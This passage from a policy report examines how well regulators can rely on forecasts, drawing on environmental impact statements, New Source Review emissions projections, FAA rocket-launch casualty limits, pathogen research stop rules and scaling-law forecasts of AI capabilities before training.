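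That rule disappeared with the other regulations in 2025, and only part of the duty survives in the statute. Agencies must use reliable data and protect the scientific integrity of their analysis. When an agency is choosing the level of review, the 2023 amendments require new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. No section requires an agency to list what it does not know or to analyze an unlikely catastrophe. Older court decisions required agencies to describe effects despite substantial uncertainty, and individual agencies can keep the 1986 approach in their own procedures. But after *Seven County*, an opponent will find it harder to win a case by arguing that an agency left out a remote danger.

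### How accurate the forecasts have been

Few researchers have checked whether the forecasts came true. The main American audit, *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987) by Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, compared 239 forecasts with conditions in the field. Ralf Buckley published a national audit for Australia in 1991.

| Audit | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
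| Bisset, 1984 | 791 predictions for four British developments | Looked for data to check each prediction | 77 checkable, of which 57 were probably accurate |
| Culhane and colleagues, 1987 | 239 forecasts from 29 US statements | Field visits and records | About 30% accurate without qualification, few clearly wrong |
| Buckley, 1991 | Numerical, testable predictions in Australian statements | Compared the predicted size of each effect with monitoring data | Average accuracy of 44% |
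| Kuipers and Maest, 2006 | 25 US hardrock mines | Compared predicted water quality with monitoring data | All predicted to meet standards, 76% broke them |

Culhane and colleagues' percentage is the share of forecasts that matched events, while Buckley's measures how close forecasts came to the actual figures. On Buckley's measure, a prediction of 100 tons of pollution scores 50% if the true figure is either 50 or 200. The forecasts he studied averaged 33% accuracy where harm exceeded the prediction and 53% elsewhere. Together with his overall average, these figures imply that harm was worse than predicted in roughly 45% of cases. Imprecision alone should not make forecasts less accurate when they underestimate harm.

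The mining study by James Kuipers and Ann Maest supports the same conclusion more strongly. Before mining began, the impact statements predicted that mitigation would keep the water within legal limits at all 25 sites. However, the mines were not a random sample, and the environmental group Earthworks promoted the study. Mining may also be unusually hard to forecast, since rock can take years to start releasing acid.

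Vagueness was a bigger problem than error. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts that Culhane and colleagues examined contained numbers, and Bisset could check only about one prediction in ten. A typical forecast, from the Sandy Butte statement, was that development "would noticeably reduce numbers of deer". Nobody could prove that wrong without knowing how large a reduction is noticeable, by what year, and compared with which count. A testable version would be that five winters after the resort opens, an aerial survey will find a herd at most 15% smaller than the average for the three winters before construction.

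Agencies have little reason to make precise forecasts in impact statements. A precise figure gives opponents something to attack in court, and the agency gains nothing later if the figure proves right. Often nobody measures conditions before construction, so there is no baseline for checking the forecast. Projects also change after approval, so the original forecast no longer describes what was built.

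### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. A federal judge later found that 3.19 million barrels of oil had entered the Gulf. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's plan for the well a year earlier without an EIS or even an environmental assessment of its own.

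The agency had relied on broader forecasts. In 2007 it published a statement covering several years of lease sales across much of the Gulf, and then a shorter assessment for the sale that included BP's site. In one analysis, it estimated that the most likely large spill would be 4,600 barrels, would largely disperse within ten days and would probably not reach land. The agency then treated BP's exploration plan as a categorical exclusion. In that plan, BP described a serious spill as unlikely and said it expected no significant harm. The actual spill was almost 700 times the size of the one in the agency's analysis.

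The agency used an estimate of the most likely spill as grounds for not studying the rare, worst one. This was a mistake because even a correct estimate of the likely spill doesn't show how bad the worst could be. The agency's rules for exclusions made exceptions for "relatively untested deep water" and for new or unusual technology, but it did not apply those exceptions to a well under about 5,000 feet of water. The law on offshore drilling also gave it only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, far too little for a full impact statement.

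The blowout followed a failed cement seal and a misread pressure test, details that an environmental review was unlikely to cover, so a full statement might not have prevented it. But a statement might have prompted someone to ask how BP would stop a leak at that depth. BP had no proven equipment ready and took 87 days to stop the flow. That August the government restricted the use of exclusions for deepwater drilling.

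### Monitoring and adaptive management

Under adaptive management, an agency approves a project on a provisional forecast, monitors specified effects to see whether the forecast is coming true, and changes the project if the measurements cross a limit. At Sandy Butte, for example, the Forest Service could have counted the deer every winter and applied a stop rule, closing some ski runs if the herd fell by more than 15%.

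In practice, agencies often leave out the limit or the duty to act on it. In a 2010 review of court cases on adaptive management, J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman found that agencies often practiced a diluted version, with vague promises to adjust later. Such a plan can do harm if it lets the agency put off a hard question until after approval.

Opponents also have trouble enforcing these promises. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management had not monitored off-road vehicles as its land-use plan had said it would. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts can compel only a specific action that the law requires, and that a general statement of intent in a plan does not qualify. The bureau also did not have to supplement its EIS, the Court held, because it had approved the plan and had no major action left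 to take. Under *Marsh*, then, new evidence has legal force mainly while the agency still has a decision to make, and monitoring usually produces evidence only after that.

Companies also have a financial reason to avoid monitoring. They will pay for studies they need to get a permit, but after that, monitoring can only bring them costs and bad news. In 2024 the Council required agencies to publish a monitoring and compliance plan in many cases where their analysis relied on mitigation, but the repeal ended that requirement within a year.

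A statute with a substantive standard lets judges review more than procedure. In 2007 a federal judge in California rejected a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small endangered fish, from the pumps that move water south. The plan set levels at which officials would meet and consider what to do, but did not require them to act. The Endangered Species Act forbids jeopardizing the species, so the judge could ask whether the measures were reasonably certain to happen. NEPA has no such standard, but an agency can make monitoring binding by writing it into a permit if another law gives it the power.

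### Does disclosure improve projects?

Supporters say having to publish a forecast changes a project before anyone files a lawsuit. An agency that must describe the harm has to employ people who understand it, and must compare its plan with alternatives. The statement also informs people who have powers the agency lacks. In *Robertson* the Court noted that the county could use the Sandy Butte statement to plan its own protection for the deer, such as through zoning. Agencies also add mitigation to bring a project's expected effects below the level that requires a full statement. This may be NEPA's most common benefit, but nobody knows how large it is, because agencies seldom check whether the mitigation works.

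Critics say courts turned a modest procedural law into an obstacle. The Cato Institute article *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that lower courts enforced the procedure so strictly that it was often fatal to federal projects, although the Supreme Court has never ruled in favor of a NEPA challenge. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) blames the Council's old rules. In its *Seven County* decision, the Supreme Court blamed judges, because agencies that feared lawsuits had written longer and longer statements. Pages added to satisfy a judge may not make a forecast more accurate.

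The two sides often cite different litigation figures. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that about one NEPA decision in 450 led to a lawsuit, but most of the decisions they counted were exclusions for minor actions. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson looked at 355 large energy and transport projects that completed a full impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and found that 28% faced a lawsuit before development. Among solar projects the share was nearly two-thirds. Lawsuits are therefore rare across all reviews but common for large projects, including some meant mainly to reduce pollution.

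There is less evidence on the benefits. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that agencies kept little data on either the costs or the benefits of their reviews. We also can't observe the projects that agencies would have approved without NEPA. Disclosure could plausibly improve projects even without accurate forecasts, since a rough forecast can help an agency find a better route for a road or help a county notice a problem. But the audits do undermine the stronger claim that the process gives decision-makers reliable forecasts.

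Congress may go further in the critics' direction. The November 2025 text of the SPEED Act, reproduced in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments* (2025), would declare NEPA "a purely procedural statute" that mandates no particular result. This would codify the Supreme Court's holding in *Robertson* but give agencies no new reason to check whether their forecasts came true.

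## Permits tied to a measurable forecast in air pollution, rocket launches and pathogen research

Many of the forecasts in environmental impact statements were too vague to check. In three other US regimes, the forecast is about something that is later measured, namely the tons of pollution from a power plant, the path of a rocket's debris or the behavior of a modified virus. These regimes differ greatly in how much power the regulator has to act before the result is known.

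| Regime | Who makes the forecast | Limit | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution from modified plants | The plant's owner, without prior approval | For sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, an increase of 40 tons a year | The owner needed a permit, and may have to pay penalties and install pollution controls |
| Rocket launches | The launch company, reviewed by the licensing agency | 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches | The company may not launch if the forecast exceeds the limit, and must investigate and correct failures in flight |
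| Pathogen research | The researcher, reviewed by the institution and the funder | No general number, though a grant can set one | The researcher stops and reports, and may lose funding |

### Projected emissions under New Source Review

The Clean Air Act's New Source Review program, which Congress created in 1977, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large new source of air pollution. Plants older than the program need a permit only if their owners modify them in a way that increases emissions. A permit usually requires the owner to install the best available pollution controls, which in an old plant can be very expensive and cut emissions drastically. The owner therefore has a strong reason to conclude that its project needs no permit, and the rules let the owner itself calculate whether the project will increase emissions.

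Pruitt's *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (2017), a memorandum by Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the method for equipment already in use:

1. The owner works out the unit's actual annual emissions over 24 consecutive months. For a power plant, those months must fall within the five years before the project.
2. It projects the highest annual emissions in any of the five years after the unit returns to regular operation. The period is ten years for some projects that increase the unit's capacity. The owner must consider all relevant information, including its own business plans and its filings with other regulators.
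3. It leaves out any emissions that the unit could have produced during the baseline period and that are unrelated to the project. The usual example is extra running because customers want more electricity, so lawyers call this the demand growth exclusion.
4. It subtracts the baseline and compares the difference with a threshold, which is 40 tons a year for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides.

If the projected increase reaches the threshold, the owner can still avoid a permit by showing that other recent changes at the plant offset it. If the increase is smaller, construction can begin. When the increase is at least half the threshold, the owner must keep records of the calculation and, in many cases, of later emissions. The owner of a power plant must also send the calculation to the authority before construction but doesn't have to wait for an answer.

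Under the regulations, a project that causes a significant increase in emissions needs a permit, even if the owner forecast no such increase. The courts have had more trouble with cases in which the forecast looks wrong but measured emissions never rise.

### The Monroe power plant

In March 2010 DTE Energy began to overhaul Unit 2 of its coal-fired power plant in Monroe, Michigan. The work cost $65 million and took 83 days, according to Justia's *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2013). On the day before it started, the company sent the state regulator a notice that contained, in effect, this calculation:

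| Item | Tons a year |
|---|---:|
| Projected increase in nitrogen oxides | 4,096 |
| Projected increase in sulfur dioxide | 3,701 |
| Total increase | 7,797 |
| Amount attributed to demand growth | 7,797 |
| Increase for the purposes of New Source Review | 0 |

Before the exclusion, each increase was roughly 100 times the threshold. The state took no action, but the EPA sued that August, arguing that Unit 2 would break down less often after the overhaul and so would run and pollute more. The owner can't exclude an increase with that cause, because it is related to the project.

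A district court ruled that the suit was premature because emissions had not risen. In March 2013 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and neighboring states, reversed that decision by two votes to one. Judge John Rogers wrote for the majority that the EPA could sue, without waiting for measurements, over a projection that broke the rules for making projections, for example by using the wrong baseline period. But the agency could not "second-guess" the owner's projection, because that would in effect make the owner get prior approval, which the rules do not require. In the law journal article *United States v. DTE Energy Co*, Schoonover (2015) called the decision flawed and warned about its effect on future enforcement.

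The ruling did not settle what to do when an owner follows the listed steps but reaches an implausible answer. The case returned to the same three judges, who each wrote a separate opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *USA v. DTE Energy Co* (2017).

Judge Martha Daughtrey thought that the EPA could examine whether the exclusion was justified, and that DTE had given it nothing to examine because the company had cited its "business and engineering judgment" without supporting facts. Unit 2 had already run whenever it could, but outages had kept it idle almost 20% of the time. The overhaul would let it run for at least 12 more days a year. When the EPA reran DTE's computer model, the results showed demand falling.

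Rogers dissented. He thought DTE had considered the relevant information and the EPA merely interpreted it differently. No regulation specified which method the company had to use for the exclusion or how detailed its explanation had to be. DTE had also offered a possible reason for its figures: Unit 2 would have to run more in 2013 to cover a long outage at Unit 1, even if demand across the system fell.

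Judge Alice Batchelder thought the EPA should lose because emissions had not gone up. But she considered herself bound by the 2013 ruling and voted with Daughtrey to let the suit continue. The government therefore won even though only one of the three judges agreed with it, as the environmental lawyer Seth Jaffe pointed out (Jaffe (2017)).

All three accepted that, after the 2013 decision, measured emissions had no bearing on whether the earlier projection had complied with the rules. That principle is sensible if the aim is to make owners forecast carefully, since a careless forecast can come true by luck. But it has the awkward consequence that a company may owe penalties for failing to get a permit for an increase that never happened.

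Emissions at Monroe were below the baseline in 2011 and 2012, but these measurements were also less conclusive than they looked. Soon after the EPA sued, the district court had ordered DTE not to run the unit more than it had before the overhaul, so the early figures are poor evidence of what the company would otherwise have done. A comparison with past emissions also leaves out the reductions that a permit would have brought. The EPA and the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had joined the suit, argued that DTE had been able to put off new pollution controls for four years and that the delay caused about 90 premature deaths a year, but no court ruled on that estimate.

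### The EPA's current policy

In a December 2017 memorandum, Pruitt gave up most of what the EPA had won. If a company follows the required procedure, the agency will not second-guess its analysis, according to the EPA's summary. The EPA also does not intend to sue unless measurements show that the project caused a significant increase in emissions, as the consulting firm ALL4 explains. There is an exception for clear errors (Morgan Lewis' *EPA Plans to Restore Policy Preventing ‘Second Guessing’ of Emissions Estimates* (2025)).

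The memorandum also lets an owner take into account, when forecasting emissions, how it intends to manage them after the project. An owner can project no significant increase because it plans to run the unit less whenever emissions approach the threshold. Such a forecast is similar to a promise, and is easier to check than a prediction about electricity demand. But the promise is not itself enforceable, and where the tracking period is five years, the EPA presumes that any increase after that period was not caused by the project.

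DTE benefited directly from Pruitt's policy. In 2020 it settled the government's claims about Unit 2 and other units, agreeing to pay a $1.8 million penalty and spend $5.5 million on replacing old buses, according to the EPA. The government had won two appeals over the projection for the 2010 overhaul of Unit 2, but it stated in the *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) that none of the relief was attributable to that overhaul, and cited Pruitt's policy as a reason.

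The policy has since changed twice. Regan's *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (2022), a one-page memorandum by the second administrator after Pruitt, withdrew it without replacing it. Zeldin's *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test* (2025) restored it that September, effective immediately. The law the Sixth Circuit laid down still stands, so a later administrator could bring such cases again. In the meantime, an owner whose projection is too low risks little unless emissions rise and someone connects the rise to the project.

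A 2020 rule has made it easier to stay below the threshold by letting owners count a project's reductions as well as its increases in the first step of the calculation. Environmental groups challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in July 2026 in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The opinion gives a hypothetical example of what the challengers feared. A plant with a 40-ton threshold makes three changes, which add 30 tons, add 60 tons and remove 25 tons. The 60-ton change alone exceeds the threshold, but if the owner combines it with the 25-ton reduction as a single project, the increase is only 35 tons. The 30-ton change is also below the threshold, so the owner avoids further review even though the plant's emissions have risen by 65 tons.

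The EPA says an owner should combine only "substantially related" changes, but that test is not a binding rule. The judges thought the statute, existing regulations and the threat of penalties gave enough protection.

They were more troubled by reductions that come long after the increase. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has been building gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without a New Source Review permit because it expects emissions to fall later. The new turbines and the units due for retirement could both run for a time. The court said the rule might be unlawful in some such cases but left the question for a challenge to a particular project.

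In May 2026 the EPA also proposed letting companies start more construction before they have a permit. The change would cover parts that emit nothing, such as concrete pads and some buildings, and is partly meant to speed up data centers (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers*). The comment period ended on June 29 (SBA Office of Advocacy, *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations*, 2026). If the EPA adopts the proposal, more companies will have already invested in a site when the authority decides on the permit, which is the kind of pressure Justice Douglas warned about in the Fermi 1 case.

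### Expected casualties from a rocket launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, limits the expected harm to the public from a failed launch. It does not require a company to show that its rocket will work, and new rockets often fail. Before granting a license, the FAA reviews the company's calculation of expected casualties, the average number of people who would be killed or seriously injured per launch if the same launch took place many times.

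For each way in which the flight could fail, the company multiplies the probability of the failure by the casualty area and by the population density. The casualty area is the area of ground within which the falling debris would seriously hurt anyone present. It then adds up the results for all the failures:

expected casualties = sum of (probability of failure × casualty area × population density)

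The total may not exceed 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. According to FAA guidance, it covers inert and explosive debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects. The risk to any individual member of the public has a separate limit of one in a million. Under the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, the company may begin the flight only if all the risks to the public meet the criteria, so even a licensed company may not launch if conditions on the day make it too dangerous.

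Suppose a rocket has a 10% chance of breaking up over an area with 0.5 people per square kilometer, and its debris would be dangerous over 0.001 square kilometers. The expected casualties are 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.00005, which is half the limit. A further 0.2% chance that it comes down in a district with 20 people per square kilometer would add 0.00004, bringing the total to 90% of the limit.

| Failure | Probability | Casualty area (km²) | People per km² | Expected casualties |
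|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breaks up over the thinly populated area | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Comes down in the more populated district | 0.002 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.00004 |
| Total | | | | 0.00009 |

The second failure is fifty times less likely than the first but adds almost as much to the expected casualties. The company can lower that figure by changing the route, clearing people from the area or fitting a system that destroys the rocket if it strays. It can also make the rocket more reliable, but it does not have to, because a rocket that is certain to explode has no expected casualties if nobody is within reach of the debris.

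The probability of failure is the weak point of the forecast, especially for a rocket that has never flown. FAA rules require the company to account for the performance of other new rockets that were developed and launched in similar circumstances. If the true chance of the first failure in the example were 30% instead of 10%, the total would be 0.00019, almost twice the limit.

A launch that hurts nobody is very weak evidence that the expected casualty total was right. Even if the total were 0.001, ten times the limit, at least 999 launches in 1,000 would injure no one. A flight can test the assumptions behind the total much better, because engineers can see how the rocket failed, where the debris went and whether the destruct system worked. The FAA's definition of a mishap reflects this by including the failure of a safety-critical system and the fall of hazardous debris outside the planned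 area, so a company has to investigate these events even when nobody is hurt.

### The first Starship flight

SpaceX launched Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, for the first time on April 20, 2023, from the coast of southern Texas. The rocket destroyed its launchpad as it lifted off, climbed to about 25 miles and exploded roughly four minutes into the flight (Insurance Journal (2023)). SpaceX had said beforehand that an explosion was quite possible, but two other outcomes differed from what it had expected.

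The first was the damage on the ground. SpaceX had fired the engines at about half their thrust and concluded that the concrete under the rocket would survive one launch. During the launch, at higher thrust, the engines dug a crater and threw chunks of concrete across the surrounding land. The US Fish and Wildlife Service reported that pulverized concrete fell up to 6.5 miles from the pad and that 3.5 acres of a state park burned.

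The destruct system was the greater concern for public safety. When the rocket lost control, the system detonated its explosives as intended, but the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke apart. A casualty estimate based on the system quickly stopping a stray rocket will be too low if the rocket can keep flying.

The explosion and debris injured nobody, because the authorities had cleared the area around the pad and the rocket broke up over the Gulf of Mexico. Keeping people at a distance protected them even though two engineering assumptions had failed. It is impossible to tell from a single launch how much of that protection was due to margin rather than luck.

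SpaceX led the investigation of the Starship mishap under FAA supervision, according to Space.com's *FAA closes investigation of SpaceX's Starship rocket launch mishap, 63 fixes needed* (2023). The final report listed 63 corrective actions, including a stronger launchpad, changes to the rocket to prevent leaks and fires, and more analysis and testing of the destruct system (FAA (2023)). SpaceX's license covered one launch, and the FAA told the company that to launch again it would have to apply for a modification and show that it had carried out the corrective actions.

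The FAA required SpaceX to complete the corrective actions "that impact public safety" before the next flight, according to an FAA statement quoted by Inside Outer Space. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said 57 of the 63 actions applied to the second flight and the rest to later ones. SpaceX put a water-cooled steel plate under the rocket and strengthened the destruct system. The FAA approved the modified license on November 15, 2023, and Starship flew again three days later. The pad held, but both parts of the rocket exploded. The FAA then required 17 more corrective actions before a third flight (Fortune (2024)).

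A license for one launch works as a hold point, because the company can't launch again until it has explained how the last result differed from the forecast. The next forecast can then draw on the new data. This puts the regulator in a much stronger position than the EPA was in at Monroe, where the owner could start work without approval.

FAA rules also allow a company to fly again before an investigation is over if the agency is satisfied about public safety. The agency let Starship do so in early 2025, about six weeks after a flight that had scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands. The next rocket broke up too, and airlines had to delay or divert flights to avoid the debris.

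### Reviewing experiments by their anticipated results

Some researchers alter pathogens in ways that could make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, perhaps to learn which natural strains threaten people or whether a vaccine would still work. A more dangerous pathogen would already exist by the time anyone measured the change, so reviewers have to base their decision on the experiment's anticipated result.

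The US government has regulated risky pathogen research mainly through its role as a funder. A framework that the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 2017 required special review of research that the department's funders "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen was one that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful, and that was likely to spread widely among people and cause serious disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other funders in the department screened proposals and referred the relevant ones to a departmental panel. The panel considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. It then advised the funder, which decided whether to fund the research.

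The framework did not define how likely a result had to be to count as reasonably anticipated. In January 2023 the US Government Accountability Office criticized the department for leaving the phrase open to different interpretations. By then the panel had reviewed only a few projects. This may be because such research is rare, or because the funders doing the screening seldom anticipated a dangerous result.

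A White House policy of May 2024 defined a result as reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need high confidence, but the definition excluded results that were technically possible but highly unlikely. The researcher made the first assessment, a committee at the institution checked it, and the funder then reviewed it. Research in the riskiest category also needed department-level federal approval. Researchers had to reassess the work as results came in.

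Unlike the FAA's limit, the definition has no number. A numerical limit would probably give a false impression of precision, because there are few comparable experiments from which to estimate a probability. But without one, two qualified reviewers can both follow the policy and reach opposite conclusions. The person who wants to do the experiment also makes the first judgment, much as an owner who wants to avoid a permit makes the first calculation in New Source Review.

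### The stop rule in the EcoHealth Alliance grant

A stop rule can deal with results that reviewers did not anticipate. The best-known example is in a 2014 NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which did part of the laboratory work.

In 2016 NIH staff asked whether some of the planned experiments fell under the government's pause on funding for certain research. EcoHealth argued that the modified viruses were unlikely to be more dangerous to people. NIH accepted this forecast but required EcoHealth to stop all experiments with any modified virus that grew more than ten times as much as the original strain, and to send the data to NIH and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

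The rule was good on paper because it specified a measurement, a comparison, a limit, and what the grant holder had to do if the result exceeded that limit. But NIH would learn of a breach only if EcoHealth recognized and reported it.

In one experiment, laboratory mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth described this in its progress report for the grant's fifth year. The report was due in September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. That October, NIH told Congress that EcoHealth should have reported the finding immediately. EcoHealth disagreed, saying that it had already given NIH data from the experiment in 2018 and that the measurements did not show the increase in growth that the condition described. NIH has said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19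 to have been its source.

The dispute over the result shows how exact a stop rule has to be. The rule's condition was about growth, but the alarm was over how sick the animals became. A pathogen can become more dangerous without crossing a limit on one measurement. The two sides would also have had less to argue about if the rule had specified when and how to measure growth.

In an audit published in January 2023, the department's inspector general found that NIH and EcoHealth had procedures for monitoring the work but had not followed them effectively. EcoHealth submitted the progress report nearly two years late, and NIH did not follow up on it until July 2021, so NIH missed the chance to examine the experiment earlier. EcoHealth also could not obtain scientific records from the Wuhan institute. In April 2020, NIH had terminated the grant without following the proper procedure.

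Like the FDA with its clinical holds, NIH needed prompt reports to step in. It had required immediate notice of a breach, but in practice it relied on an annual report, and it let that report go missing. A stop rule for a virus or an AI training run is much safer if someone other than the permit holder sees the measurements as they arrive.

The department suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024. In January 2025, more than five years after the progress report was due, it barred EcoHealth from receiving federal funds for five years.

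### The 2025 executive order

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until a new policy was ready. It also required them to end such funding in countries of concern, including China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement, so agencies had to apply the order's own broad definition.

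NIH asked grant holders to identify research that might meet the definition, and in July 2025 it suspended dozens of projects. Scientists objected that some of these, on tuberculosis, posed no unusual danger to the public. If the scientists were right, those suspensions were false alarms, which a vague standard makes likely. The earlier policies mostly did not cover research without federal money. The order does not settle how to review such research, but it asked officials to propose a strategy.

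The order also changes what a researcher has to forecast. The 2024 policy was based on the results experts would expect. The order covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks "or achieves" one of several listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. An experiment can therefore fall under the order because of a result that nobody wanted or expected. This closes a gap in the earlier policy, but a researcher can't be sure in advance that an experiment will comply. A researcher who violates the order can lose up to five years of federal funding for life sciences, and the government may also hold the employer responsible. If officials treat a surprising result as a violation, researchers will have a strong reason not to report one.

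## How well AI capability can be forecast before training

A developer seeking permission to train a frontier model would have to estimate what the model will be able to do, much as a rocket company estimates before a launch how many people a failure could hurt. Developers can forecast a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, quite accurately from much smaller models. A regulator would most want to know about particular abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system, but these are harder to forecast.

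### What a developer could put in an application

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 1.9 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 15%. An application could build on this measure in four steps:

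1. The developer trains several small models by the method it plans to use for the large one, and measures the loss of each.
2. It fits a scaling law to the results, commonly L(C) = L0 + aC^(−b). Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. L0 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant a sets the size of the removable part, and b sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows.
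3. It converts the forecast loss into scores on particular tasks, using models whose loss and scores it already knows.
4. It adds an allowance for improvements from reinforcement learning, software tools and better prompts.

Suppose the small runs give L0 = 1.7, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, with compute C measured in multiples of the smallest run's. The smallest model then has a loss of 2.20. A model with 100 times the compute should reach about 2.02, and one with 10,000 times the compute about 1.90.

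OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known use of this method. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run started, without using any of the run's results.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, this time from models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute. It registered these forecasts before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, the only one it plotted, was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

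Leaving out the hardest problems matters most for licensing, because the method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, and a regulator is most worried about tasks that no smaller model can do. Trends can also reverse. Earlier models did worse as they grew on a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, but GPT-4 did very well. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large training runs.

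### Why a good loss forecast can give a poor capability forecast

A small change in a model's loss can greatly change its chance of success at a task. Suppose the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is the chance of success, change by 50 for each unit of loss. If the loss forecast is off by up to 0.02 in either direction, which is about 1% of a loss of 1.9, the log-odds shift by up to 1. If the developer forecasts a 50% chance of success, the true chance could then be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. For a forecast of 5%, the range is about 2% to 13%.

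The way tests are scored adds more error. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share fell to 40% when they measured that probability relative to the other answer choices, and fell further when they marked each answer simply right or wrong.

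This happens because a model's probabilities for the wrong answers change too. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but chooses the wrong one.

Cyberattacks pose a similar problem to multiple-choice tests because an attack usually takes many steps. If an attack has ten independent steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time, the model completes the whole attack about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

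Scores cannot always be predicted from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Results also depended on the set-up. One set of common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in one research project and a clean one in another. The models came from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome these difficulties.

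Some newer results are more encouraging. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve as loss fell, whatever the model's size or training strategy. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a method that forecasts loss from compute, then accuracy from loss. The method is fitted separately for 17 selected tasks, and the results are converted into a combined score. For a model left out of the fitting, the forecast score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865.

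Both results are for combined scores, in which errors on separate tasks can cancel out. That cancellation doesn't help a regulator concerned about one dangerous ability. The model in the second test also used about 1/16,000 of the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4.

Training data may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, loss corresponds to capability as long as the pre-training data stays the same. This makes forecasting harder for an applicant with a new mix of data, because small models trained on that mix will fail at the hardest tasks. For those tasks, the applicant has to work out how loss translates into capability from older, larger models trained on different data.

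Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to forecast scores instead of choosing a formula. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped scaling law. But the network needs a model's earlier scores as well as its losses, so it suits a run already under way, not an application made before training.

### Forecasting the effects of reinforcement learning, tools and prompts

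In 2023 OpenAI found that post-training had little effect on GPT-4's exam results, but this can no longer be safely assumed for newer models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, finds that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The extra training can take little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

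Khatri and colleagues proposed a separate law for this stage:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R(C) is the share of problems solved, R0 is the share solved at the start, and A is the ceiling the model approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on math problems (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. In three repeated runs of the same method, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

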